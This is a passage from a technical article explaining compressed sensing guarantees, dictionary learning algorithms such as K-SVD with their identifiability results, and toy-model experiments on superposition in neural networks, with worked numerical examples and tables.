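holds for every $f$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries, where $\|f\|^2$ is the sum of squares. A small $\delta_k$ means that $D$ nearly preserves the length of every $k$-sparse vector. It can't do so for all vectors, because with more columns than rows it must send some of them to zero. What matters is that those vectors are not sparse.

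For the three directions, $\delta_1 = 0$ because each has length one. Mapping a vector with two nonzero entries changes its squared length by at most half, so $\delta_2 = 0.5$. The vector (1, 1, 1) maps to zero, so $\delta_3 = 1$.

If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, no two $k$-sparse vectors can share the same measurements, by the argument about differences above. To show that L1 finds the right one, Candes and Tao need a stricter condition, which also limits the overlap between combinations of separate groups of columns:

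$$\delta_k + \theta_{k,k} + \theta_{k,2k} < 1$$

Here $\theta_{k,k'}$ is the largest dot product between a combination of $k$ columns and a combination of $k'$ different columns, where the squared weights in each combination sum to one. Any $D$ that meets the condition is guaranteed to work for every $k$-sparse vector. When $D$ is drawn at random, the only uncertainty is whether it meets the condition.

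The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The three directions fail it even for one active entry, since 0 + 0.5 + 0.71 is above 1, yet L1 recovers one active entry every time. For large random matrices with half as many measurements as unknowns, Candes and Tao could prove the condition only when at most about 0.023% of the entries were non-zero. They called their bounds "overly pessimistic", and in their experiments with 1,024 unknowns and 512 measurements, L1 recovered the vector every time when fewer than about 17% of the entries were non-zero.

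### How many measurements

For random $D$, the number of measurements that L1 needs grows as $k \log(n/k)$, up to a constant. Elhage and colleagues borrowed this bound. With $n$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 100, the bound is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920, times the constant. Raising $n$ a thousandfold, to a billion, increases the 920 only to about 1,610.

No method can do much better if it must also be stable, meaning that its error stays in proportion to how far $f$ is from exactly sparse. *The Gelfand widths of $\ell_p$-balls for $0<p\leq 1$* (2010) proves that any stable method needs at least a constant times $k \ln(en/k)$ measurements. The proof uses a packing argument. There are roughly $(n/k)^k$ ways to choose which entries are active, and many of these choices are very different from one another. A stable method must keep the measurements of such vectors apart, with a margin around each.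 The number of separate balls that fit into $m$ dimensions grows only exponentially with $m$, so $m$ must be at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of choices, which is $k \log(n/k)$. The bound does not apply to the exhaustive search that needs only $2k+1$ measurements, because that search assumes exact sparsity and no noise.

Other assumptions can lower the bound. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) reports a result by Wei Dai and Olgica Milenkovic for vectors whose entries are whole numbers within a fixed range. For these vectors, recovery that tolerates a limited amount of noise requires only a constant times $k \log n / \log k$ measurements, or about 300 times that constant in the same example.

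Choosing each measurement based on earlier results, for example to home in on the large coefficients, hardly helps. Donoho proved that for compressible signals it improves the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

Donoho and Tanner worked out the constants for Gaussian matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. When $n$ is much larger than $k$ and both are large, L1 recovers a typical $k$-sparse vector once $m$ exceeds about $2k \ln(n/m)$. An $m$ above about $2ek \ln(n/(m\sqrt\pi))$, where $e \approx 2.718$, is enough to recover every $k$-sparse vector with a single $D$. Solving these two conditions for $m$ gives the two middle figures below.

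| Method, for $n$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 100 | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, no noise | 201 |
| L1, typical sparse vector | about 1,330 |
| L1, every sparse vector | about 2,870 |
| Coherence guarantee, smallest possible overlaps | about 38,000 |
| Measuring each entry separately | 1,000,000 |

Both L1 figures come from formulas for the limit of very large problems. The figure for recovering every sparse vector is too optimistic at realistic sizes, because the true threshold approaches the formula's value slowly as problems grow.

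### A sharp boundary between success and failure

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe how L1 recovery fails abruptly as more entries become active. For Gaussian matrices, the change occurs along a curve in the plane of two ratios, $m/n$ (measurements to unknowns) and $k/m$ (active entries to measurements). As the problem grows with both ratios fixed, the fraction of sparse vectors that L1 recovers tends to 1 below the curve and to 0 above it.

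The three directions illustrate the geometry behind the proof. In three dimensions, the vectors with an L1 norm of at most 1 form an octahedron, with corners at plus and minus one on each axis. Applying $D$ flattens it into a regular hexagon with corners at $\pm d_1$, $\pm d_2$ and $\pm d_3$. Minimizing L1 recovers a sparse vector exactly when the corner, edge or face it belongs to lands on the boundary of the flattened shape. All six corners do, so any single active entry is recovered. Only six of the octahedron's twelve edges do, so half of the sign patterns with two active entries are recovered. Those six edges join corners of opposite sign, such as $d_1$ and $-d_2$, while edges between corners of the same sign, such as $d_1$ and $d_2$, fall inside. The general theorem comes from counting the faces that stay on the boundary when the same kind of shape is flattened in high dimensions.

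Non-negative codes correspond to a simpler shape with fewer faces that can be lost, and their curve lies higher. For 1,000 unknowns and 500 measurements, the limiting thresholds are as follows.

| Largest number of active entries | Signed code | Non-negative code |
|---|---|---|
| L1 recovers the typical vector | 192 | 279 |
| L1 recovers every vector | 44 | 66 |

The rows differ in whether the positions and signs of the nonzero entries are random or worst-case. Non-negativity helps a lot here, but it helps less as measurements become scarce. When $m$ is a tiny fraction of $n$, the typical thresholds for signed and non-negative codes are the same to a first approximation.

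The theorem covers Gaussian matrices, but few real measuring devices produce those. Donoho and Tanner therefore ran 2,948,000 optimisations with eight other kinds of matrix, including random zeros and ones and randomly chosen rows of a cosine transform. They counted a recovery as exact if it was correct to six digits. The boundary appeared in nearly the same place each time. Statistical tests detected small differences from the Gaussian case, but these shrank as the problems grew, and so did the width of the zone between success and failure. The paper doesn't prove the agreement in general, and it can't hold for every matrix, because if all the entries of $D$ are ones, every measurement is the same sum.

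### What the guarantees assume

Real measurements contain noise, and a code that fits them exactly also fits the noise. In the plane, suppose the true code is (1, 0, 0) but an error of 0.1 turns the measurement from (1, 0) into (1, 0.1). The exact fit with the lowest L1 is then about (0.94, 0, −0.12), whose third entry should be zero. The usual remedy is to accept any code that fits to within the expected noise and minimise L1 among those. TU Berlin's *The Restricted Isometry Property*, a set of teaching notes, explains that restricted isometry then gives stable recovery, meaning that the error in the code is at most a constant times the noise. Small false entries can still remain, and the guarantee is of little use unless the noise has a known limit.

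The code must also be sparse, or nearly so. Candes and Tao extend their result to vectors whose entries, sorted by size, fall off as a power law. L1 minimization then recovers the vector about as accurately as would be possible if the positions of the largest entries were known in advance. If many entries are of moderate size, a few entries can't approximate the vector well, and the guarantee is weak. Donoho treats sparsity in a known basis as an empirical fact about images and similar signals, supported by decades of successful compression, so a new kind of data would need its own evidence of sparsity.

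The strongest results also depend on where $D$ came from. An engineer can draw it at random and rely on the theorem that random matrices almost always have the restricted isometry property. Checking the property directly for a given matrix means examining every small subset of columns, and there are too many subsets for this to be practical, just as there are for exhaustive search. Computing coherence takes only one dot product per pair of columns, but low coherence guarantees much less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* includes low coherence and sparsity in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis. There they are assumptions about neural networks, and whether language models satisfy them is an empirical question.

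All of these results assume that $D$ is known, and even a modest error in it can produce false entries. Suppose that $d_1$ points along (1, 0), but the researcher believes it is 10 degrees away, at (0.98, 0.17). The true code is again (1, 0, 0), and there is no noise. L1 returns about (0.92, −0.18, 0), where the false $d_2$ entry compensates for the wrong angle. An engineer who built the measuring device can avoid such errors by calibrating it, but someone who has only the data vectors must estimate the directions and the codes together, and the theorems of compressed sensing don't establish when that is possible.

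## Dictionary learning: recovery when the directions are unknown

Dictionary learning estimates the directions and the codes together, from the data vectors alone. Olshausen and Field's model did this for image patches in 1996. Signal-processing researchers then built faster algorithms for the task, and later worked out when the answer is the only possible one. For $N$ data vectors, a standard form of the problem is

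$$\min_{D,\,f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(N)}} \;\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(\tfrac12\big\|x^{(t)}-Df^{(t)}\big\|^2+\lambda\big\|f^{(t)}\big\|_1\Big)$$

where no atom may be longer than one. The letters now return to their roles in the shared equation, so each $x$ has $n$ entries and $D$ has $m$ atoms. As before, $k$ is the number of active atoms in a code.

### Two unknowns multiplied together

The problem is convex in the codes when $D$ is fixed, and convex in $D$ when the codes are fixed. In either case, any point from which no small step lowers the loss is a best solution. But the problem is not convex in both together, as Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) point out in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*. For example, suppose the data is a single number $x = 1$, with one atom $d$, one strength $f$ and no penalty. Both $d = f = 1$ and $d = f = -1$ fit exactly, because only the product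 matters. Halfway between them is $d = f = 0$, which doesn't fit. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions is also a best solution. Without convexity, an algorithm that only takes steps that lower the loss can stop at a poor solution, and where it stops depends on where it started.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Swapping two atoms, along with the matching entries of every code, leaves every $Df$ unchanged. So does reversing an atom's direction and the signs of its strengths, unless the strengths must be non-negative. Requiring the atoms to have length one fixes their scale but not their order. More data can't resolve these ambiguities, so identifiability theorems guarantee recovery of the dictionary only up to order and scale.

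### Alternating minimisation

Each half of the problem is manageable once the other is fixed, so most algorithms alternate between them. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) relate this approach to K-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. K-means assigns each data vector to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. This is an extreme form of sparse coding in which each vector uses one atom, with a strength of exactly one. Dictionary learning allows several atoms and any strengths.

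Kjersti Engan and co-workers introduced the method of optimal directions in 1999. It starts each round by coding every data vector with the current dictionary. One option for this step is orthogonal matching pursuit, a form of matching pursuit that refits all the chosen strengths after each new atom. The method then holds the codes fixed and replaces the whole dictionary with the one that gives the lowest squared error:

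$$D = XF^{\top}\big(FF^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the data vectors, and the columns of $F$ are their codes. Finally, the method rescales the atoms to length one and starts the next round. Olshausen and Field's learning rule takes a small step towards the same dictionary, and Aharon and colleagues note that infinitely many such steps, with the codes held fixed, would reach it. The method's drawback is that it must invert the $m \times m$ matrix $FF^{\top}$, which becomes nearly impractical for very large dictionaries.

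K-SVD has the same coding step but updates one atom at a time, together with that atom's strengths. SVD stands for singular value decomposition, which can find the single direction that best fits a set of vectors when each vector has its own strength along it. The update for atom $j$ goes as follows.

1. Collect the data vectors whose codes use atom $j$.
2. Subtract from each of them the contributions of all the other atoms.
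3. Find the direction and the strengths that best fit what remains, and put them in place of the old atom and its old strengths.
4. Move on to the next atom, using the new strengths.

Suppose three data vectors use an atom that points along (1, 0), and step 2 leaves (1.2, 1.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). All three lie on one line, so step 3 turns the atom to (0.6, 0.8) and sets its strengths to 2, 1 and −1. If step 3 included the vectors that don't use the atom, the decomposition would give nearly all of them a non-zero strength, and the codes would no longer be sparse. The coding step is still needed, because the set of vectors using each atom could never grow through atom updates alone. Aharon and colleagues also tried updating all the atoms in parallel from the same old codes, but this gave a worse dictionary and typically took more than four times as many rounds.

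Updating an atom never raises the squared error, but the coding step can, because pursuit algorithms are approximate and may return a worse code than the previous one. Keeping the old code when this happens guarantees convergence, though only to a local minimum. The K-SVD experiments converged without this safeguard.

K-SVD cannot update an atom that no data vector uses. Aharon and colleagues replace any atom that too few vectors use with the data vector that the dictionary currently represents worst, rescaled to length one. If two atoms nearly coincide, they replace one of them in the same way. According to Mairal and colleagues, every dictionary learning method sometimes produces unused atoms, and the common remedy is to replace them with randomly chosen training vectors. The K-SVD rule assumes that all atoms are about equally important, so it may discard an atom that represents a real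 but rare ingredient of the data, because few vectors use it.

Aharon and co-authors tested K-SVD on artificial data generated from a known dictionary of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions. Each of the 1,500 vectors was a mixture of three atoms, with varying amounts of noise. They then counted how many atoms each algorithm recovered almost exactly. K-SVD recovered more than an earlier method based on a prior over dictionaries, although the gap narrowed with a smaller dictionary and more rounds.

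These algorithms go through the entire training set in every round, which becomes slow with millions of examples. Mairal and colleagues instead process one example, or a small batch, at a time. Their algorithm codes the new example and adds the result to two running totals, $\sum f f^{\top}$ and $\sum x f^{\top}$. It then updates the atoms from these totals, without storing past examples. On a million image patches, with dictionaries of 256 to 1,024 atoms, it reached any given loss sooner than the full-set version. Plain stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, did about as well once they tuned its step size carefully. They proved that their method converges to a stationary point, where no small change lowers the loss to a first approximation. However, neither it nor any other algorithm they knew of was certain to find the best dictionary.

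### What engineers wanted from a dictionary

Engineers judged a dictionary mainly by how well it reconstructed signals. The slides *Image Denoising Via Learned Dictionaries and Sparse representations* (Elad, 2006) define a dictionary's quality as its total squared error when each example may use at most $L$ atoms. This measure does not depend on whether the atoms are meaningful to people.

The K-SVD experiments on images used the same kind of measure. Aharon and co-authors trained 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of face photographs, each 8 × 8 pixels, and tested them on one new face. To test inpainting (filling in missing parts of an image), they deleted between 20% and 90% of the pixels, coded each patch from the remaining pixels, and used the code to fill the gaps. The learned dictionary gave a lower root-mean-square error than two standard dictionaries of the same size, one built from step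 patterns and one from cosine waves. For compression, they measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale of squared error, at a given number of bits per pixel. The learned dictionary was up to 1–2 decibels better at low bit rates, or about 20–37% lower in squared error. It had the advantage of being trained on faces, and Aharon and co-authors presented the tests only as a proof of concept.

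Denoising works on the same principle. A few atoms can't describe random noise well, so a code with few active atoms leaves most of it out. Elad and Aharon (2006), in *Image Denoising via Learned Dictionaries and Sparse Representation*, trained the dictionary on the noisy image itself and reported results that matched and sometimes beat the leading methods of the time. By 2009 the online algorithm could learn a dictionary from a 12-megapixel photograph and use it to fill holes in the image.

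Mairal and colleagues mention that researchers in machine learning and statistics used related factorisations to obtain a few interpretable components. One of these, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in the atoms or the codes, and on photographs of faces it finds more localised parts than an unconstrained factorisation does. Two different dictionaries with the same error are equally good for denoising or compression, so the difference between them matters only to someone who wants to know what the data are made of.

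### When two dictionaries fit the same data

Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Both atoms are active in both vectors. A different dictionary, with the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), fits the data just as well.

| Data vector | Code with the true atoms | Code with the rival atoms |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |

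Both dictionaries rebuild the data exactly, with two active atoms each time. The L1 norms are also the same, at 3 for the first vector and 4 for the second. If the only requirement is to use at most two atoms, more data of this kind wouldn't help distinguish the dictionaries, because any two directions that aren't parallel can build every vector in the plane.

Now suppose only one atom is active at a time, and the data are (2, 0) and (0, 3). Each vector's code has one nonzero entry with the true atoms but two with the rival atoms, which give the codes (1.2, 1.6) and (2.4, −1.8). Any two-atom dictionary that represents each vector with one nonzero entry must have an atom along each axis, so it is the true dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms.

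Sparse codes aren't enough to recover the atoms if the same atoms always appear together. Suppose there are three atoms in three dimensions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with two active at a time. If every pair occurs often enough, the data fill three planes, and any two of these planes meet along a line that contains an atom. But if the second and third atoms never occur together, the data fill only two planes, which determine only the first atom. Replacing the second atom with (0.71, 0.71, 0) would still allow every data vector to be built from two atoms. For the vector (3, 1, 0), this wrong atom even lowers the L1 norm of the code, from 4 to 3.41.

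A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found the true directions. Mairal and colleagues observed that different starting points led to very similar losses, but that doesn't show that they led to the same atoms. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using artificial data with four known directions. A model reached almost zero reconstruction error, but its learned directions matched none of the four.

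Independent component analysis can identify a dictionary by assuming that the strengths vary independently of one another, instead of assuming sparsity. This is enough for a square dictionary unless the strengths follow a normal distribution, in which case the data can look the same after a rotation and the atoms can't be recovered.

### Conditions for a unique dictionary

The three planes illustrate the idea behind the general uniqueness theorems. When each example has $k$ active atoms, all examples that use the same $k$ atoms lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. If we can find these subspaces, we can recover the atoms from their intersections.

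Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a theorem of this kind. It requires any $2k$ atoms to be linearly independent, the same condition that made $k$-sparse codes unique in compressed sensing. Every possible set of $k$ atoms must also occur in at least $k+1$ examples. Any $k$ vectors fit in some $k$-dimensional subspace, so it takes at least $k+1$ examples in the same subspace to show that they share their atoms. Finally, the examples must have no accidental linear dependencies. Those with the same $k$ active atoms must span all $k$ dimensions, and any $k+1$ examples that don't all share the same atoms must span $k+1$ dimensions.

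The total is $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ examples. For 100 atoms with five active at a time, that is about 450 million.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, closed a gap in this result. The earlier theorem compared the true dictionary only with others that met similar conditions, and theirs covers every dictionary with $k$-sparse codes. If the strengths are random, the same number of examples as before is enough with probability one. A single fixed set of codes that works for every suitable dictionary needs more examples, $k\binom{m}{k}^2$. When the conditions hold, any algorithm that reconstructs all the data exactly from $k$-sparse codes must have found the true dictionary. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such codes, and it assumes that there is no noise. The number of examples is also probably far higher than necessary,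 as Hillar and Sommer acknowledge. With random strengths, it would be 78,400 for the artificial K-SVD data, and that test used 1,500.

Their motivation came from neuroscience. Only a small fraction of the neurons in one brain area send fibres to another, so a large sparse pattern of activity may have to pass through a bottleneck. If the fibres carry linear mixtures of that activity, the receiving area could recover the original pattern by dictionary learning, without knowing how it was mixed. This closely resembles the later idea of superposition in artificial networks, where sparse features outnumber neurons and dictionary learning is used to separate them. Both authors were affiliated with the Redwood Center, where Olah and colleagues later gave their informal presentation, so interpretability researchers may have met the idea there.

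The same paper shows that a correct atom may have no visible structure. When image patches pass through a random twofold compression before learning, the learned atoms look like noise, but correlating their strengths with the original patches recovers the familiar edge-like patterns. Hillar and Sommer conclude that visible structure in the atoms shouldn't be the only test of success. An atom learned from a language model's activations is likewise a list of numbers that is hard to interpret without looking at the inputs that make it active.

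### Algorithms with guarantees

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) reduced the number of examples needed by assuming that the codes are random. The dictionary is square, with as many atoms as dimensions, and each atom is active in each example independently with the same probability. For $n$ atoms, a number of examples proportional to $n \log n$ then determines the dictionary with high probability. For 100 atoms, this is about 460 times a constant, instead of hundreds of millions. The number can't be much lower when each example uses only a few atoms, because every atom has to appear at least once.

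The saving comes from following one atom across all the examples, instead of all the atoms in one example as in the earlier theorems. Each atom has a row of strengths, one per example, most of them zero. Since different atoms are active in different examples, adding two rows gives a row with more non-zero entries than either. The sparsest linear combinations of the data matrix's rows are therefore the atoms' own rows, up to scale. Searching for them directly is intractable, so the algorithm minimises the L1 norm instead, by solving a series of linear programs. It provably works with up to roughly $\sqrt n$ active atoms per example, given about $n^2 \log^2 n$ examples. Slightly above that number of active atoms, algorithms of this type fail with high probability.

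A square dictionary cannot be overcomplete. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave an efficient algorithm for the overcomplete case that avoids the circularity of needing the codes to find the atoms and the atoms to find the codes. It starts by taking the dot product of two data vectors, each with $k$ active atoms. If active atoms have strengths of at least one in absolute value, any atom the vectors share contributes at least one to the size of the dot product. The other overlaps, about $k^2$ of them, are each at most the coherence $\mu$, and with random signs they add up to only about $k\mu$. With a coherence of 0.01 and 20 active atoms, this background is about 0.2, so a large dot product is good evidence of a shared atom.

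The algorithm then groups the examples into overlapping clusters, one for each atom. Because each example belongs to several clusters, two examples can each share an atom with a third without all three having an atom in common. The algorithm therefore tests triples or larger groups as well as pairs. Within a cluster, the data vary most along the shared atom, so the direction of greatest variance is an estimate of that atom. Finally, alternating updates refine the estimates.

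| Result | Atoms | Active atoms per example | Examples, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, uniqueness | any $2k$ independent | $k$, in every combination | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, uniqueness | any $2k$ independent | at most $k$, in every combination | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ for random strengths |
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | square and invertible | random, up to a fixed fraction of $n$ | $n \log n$ |
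| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | square and invertible | random, up to about $\sqrt n$ | $n^2 \log^2 n$ |
| Arora and colleagues, algorithm | overcomplete, low coherence | up to about $1/(\mu \log n)$, and at most about $m^{2/5}$ | $(m^2/k^2 + mk^2)\log m$ |

The sparsity limit in the last row is within a logarithmic factor of the coherence guarantee for a known dictionary, as long as $k$ also stays below $m^{2/5}$. So under these assumptions, not knowing the directions makes the limit on $k$ only slightly stricter. But the assumptions about the codes are demanding. The non-zero strengths must average zero, have magnitudes bounded away from zero, and be independent of one another once the set of active atoms is fixed. No three atoms may occur together much more often than they would by chance. Real data can easily break this last condition, since features such as the eyes, nose and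 mouth in photographs of faces usually appear together.

The algorithms that engineers used have weaker guarantees. Arora and colleagues explain that the starting dictionary may be so far from the truth that the coding step behaves erratically, and that the method may settle on atoms too similar for sparse recovery to work, though they add that these methods often work in practice. Schnass, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD loss, assuming evenly spread atoms and random strengths with symmetric signs. A local minimum keeps the algorithm at the right answer once it gets close, but doesn't ensure that it gets there from a random start.

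## Superposition: more features than neurons

Researchers assumed that photographs were sparse mixtures of hidden directions because of the statistics of natural images, and they made the same assumption about the activation vectors of neural networks because there were neurons they couldn't interpret.

### From polysemantic neurons to a hypothesis

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the modern discussion to studies of neurons in neural networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues noted that some neurons fired for unrelated concepts.

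In 2020 Olah and colleagues added a case in which the mixing looked useful. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network already had a clean car neuron, so detecting cars didn't require the mixing. They called it superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

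Elhage and colleagues developed this suggestion into a general hypothesis. The extra features fit because their directions are almost at right angles. One active feature then makes others look slightly active, which the researchers call interference.

"Toy Models of Superposition" gives two mathematical reasons to find superposition plausible. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Compressed sensing shows that one can often recover a sparse vector from fewer numbers than it has entries. Neither result shows that training a network would produce superposition.

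### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and co-authors trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input to $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

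$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that the network assigns to feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{\top}$ takes its dot product with every direction, $b$ shifts the results, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Training lowers the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, $I_i = 0.7^i$, so each feature mattered 70% as much as the one before.

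Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. It represents the five most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, much as principal component analysis would. Elhage and co-authors explain this by rewriting the loss of the linear network, roughly, as

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \|W_i\|^2\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. In a linear network, representing more features than there are neurons never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second.

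Some interference causes no error because the ReLU removes it. If only feature $i$ is active and its direction has a negative overlap with that of feature $j$, the output for $j$ is negative before the ReLU and zero after it. A negative bias can also remove the interference from small positive overlaps.

Five features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors arranged as a regular pentagon. Each vector has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the ReLU removes the two false outputs of −0.81 but leaves the two of 0.31. Setting every bias to −0.45 and lengthening the vectors by about 20% removes these as well and keeps the active feature's output at 1. However, a feature of strength 0.5 then comes out at only 0.28.

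Elhage and co-authors found this pentagon when they trained a network with five features and two dimensions. With dense data, the network represented only the two most important features. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five as a pentagon. In the network with 20 features, superposition started among the less important features and spread to the most important ones as sparsity rose.

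### An abrupt change of strategy

The losses are easy to calculate in the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. Suppose both features have importance 1 and the network has no biases. The network could represent one feature and drop the other, store both in the same direction, or store them in opposite directions.

| Weights | Loss | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.1$ |
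|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), second feature dropped | $p/3$ | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| (0.71, 0.71), same direction | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| (1, −1), opposite directions | $p^2/3$ | 0.270 | 0.003 |

With opposite directions, the network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, so this arrangement works well for sparse features. Among these three options, the best one switches from the same direction to opposite directions at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57. The two loss curves cross there, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other instead of rotating gradually.

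Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, in the loose sense of a discontinuous change. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time, and trained ten networks at each setting. The trained networks fell into regions much like those they had calculated. Their calculation left out the same-direction option, which Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, found when he exactly solved the case without biases. They published his result as an invited comment.

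Less important features have to be sparser for superposition to be worthwhile. If the second feature has importance 0.1, representing the two features in opposite directions is better than dropping the second only when $p$ is below about 0.18.

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research each replicated some of the experiments. The Redwood group also found that the phase-change boundaries look quite different with other activation functions, so their location depends partly on the chosen network.

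### Triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

With many features of equal importance and sparsity, the directions settle into regular shapes. Elhage and co-authors trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In a pair of opposite directions, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. With three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the compressed sensing example, each feature has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

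As sparsity increased, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions instead of falling smoothly. These were 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charged particles that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The resemblance follows from the loss, because if every represented feature has a direction of length one, only the interference term can change, and lowering it pushes the directions apart.

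In the experiments, the networks placed features that tend to occur together at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there wasn't. When there was too little space even for that, they merged the two features into a single direction, their principal component. They placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues write that some of this geometric structure seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly specific to the toy model. They expect superposition and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks more reliably than the geometry. Real features surely differ in importance and sparsity, and these differences distort the geometry even in the toy model.

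### Computing absolute values

Storing features in few dimensions would be of limited use if a network had to unpack them before doing anything with them. To test whether a network can compute with overlapping features, Elhage and co-authors trained one to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using a hidden layer of 40 neurons. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a value between −1 and 1. The network was

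$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b)$$

The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Forty neurons would then compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly and leave the other 80 features without neurons. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before it, so computing only the first 20 would already avoid most of the loss.

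Every neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, and still did when each feature was active 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and served the less important features. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. The network could compute absolute values only by using the hidden ReLUs, so it was computing with mixed features as well as storing them.

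The weights showed one way to do this. A neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2)$ and add half its output to $y_1$ and twice its output to $y_2$. When $x_2 = -1$ and $x_1 = 0$, the neuron outputs 0.5, adding the correct 1 to $y_2$ and only 0.25 to $y_1$. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, it outputs 2, adding the correct 1 to $y_1$ but an incorrect 4 to $y_2$. A second neuron pushes $y_2$ far below zero whenever $x_1$ is positive, and the final ReLU removes the negative value. The uneven weights concentrate the interference in one output, where a single inhibiting neuron can cancel it.

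The experiment doesn't measure how much computation superposition adds. Elhage and co-authors point out that changing the sparsity of the data changes the task, so the losses of networks trained at different sparsities can't be compared. Absolute value also treats each feature separately, whereas most useful computation combines features.

### The same equation in four settings

The toy model's $x$ corresponds to the sparse vector $f$ in the shared equation, its $W$ to the dictionary $D$, and its $h$ to the data vector $x$. The table uses the shared equation's notation.

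| | Olshausen and Field's model | Compressed sensing | Toy model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse vector $f$ | activities of neurons | unknown signal | artificial features | features |
| Directions $D$ | image patterns | measurement directions | columns of $W$ | feature directions |
| Dense vector $x$ | pixels | measurements | hidden layer | activations of neurons |
| What the researcher knows | $x$ | $x$ and $D$ | all three | $x$ |
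| Source of $D$ | learned from images | chosen by an engineer | learned in training | learned in training |
| Route from $x$ back to $f$ | search for each patch | L1 minimisation | $W^{\top}$, bias and ReLU | unknown |

Neurons are the sparse code in sparse coding but the dense vector in superposition. Sparse coding explains why the visual cortex might have so many neurons, while superposition explains what a network might do with too few to give each feature its own. Evidence for one theory is therefore not evidence for the other, even though they use the same algebra.

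### Four differences from compressed sensing

The toy model is closer to compressed sensing, because it compresses a sparse vector and recovers it. Elhage and colleagues list four differences:

1. Compressed sensing recovers the vector by solving an optimisation problem, but the toy model has only one matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU.
2. Compressed sensing counts the non-zero entries of a vector, while the toy model fixes the probability that each entry is zero. In a large model the two nearly agree, because the number of active features stays close to its average.
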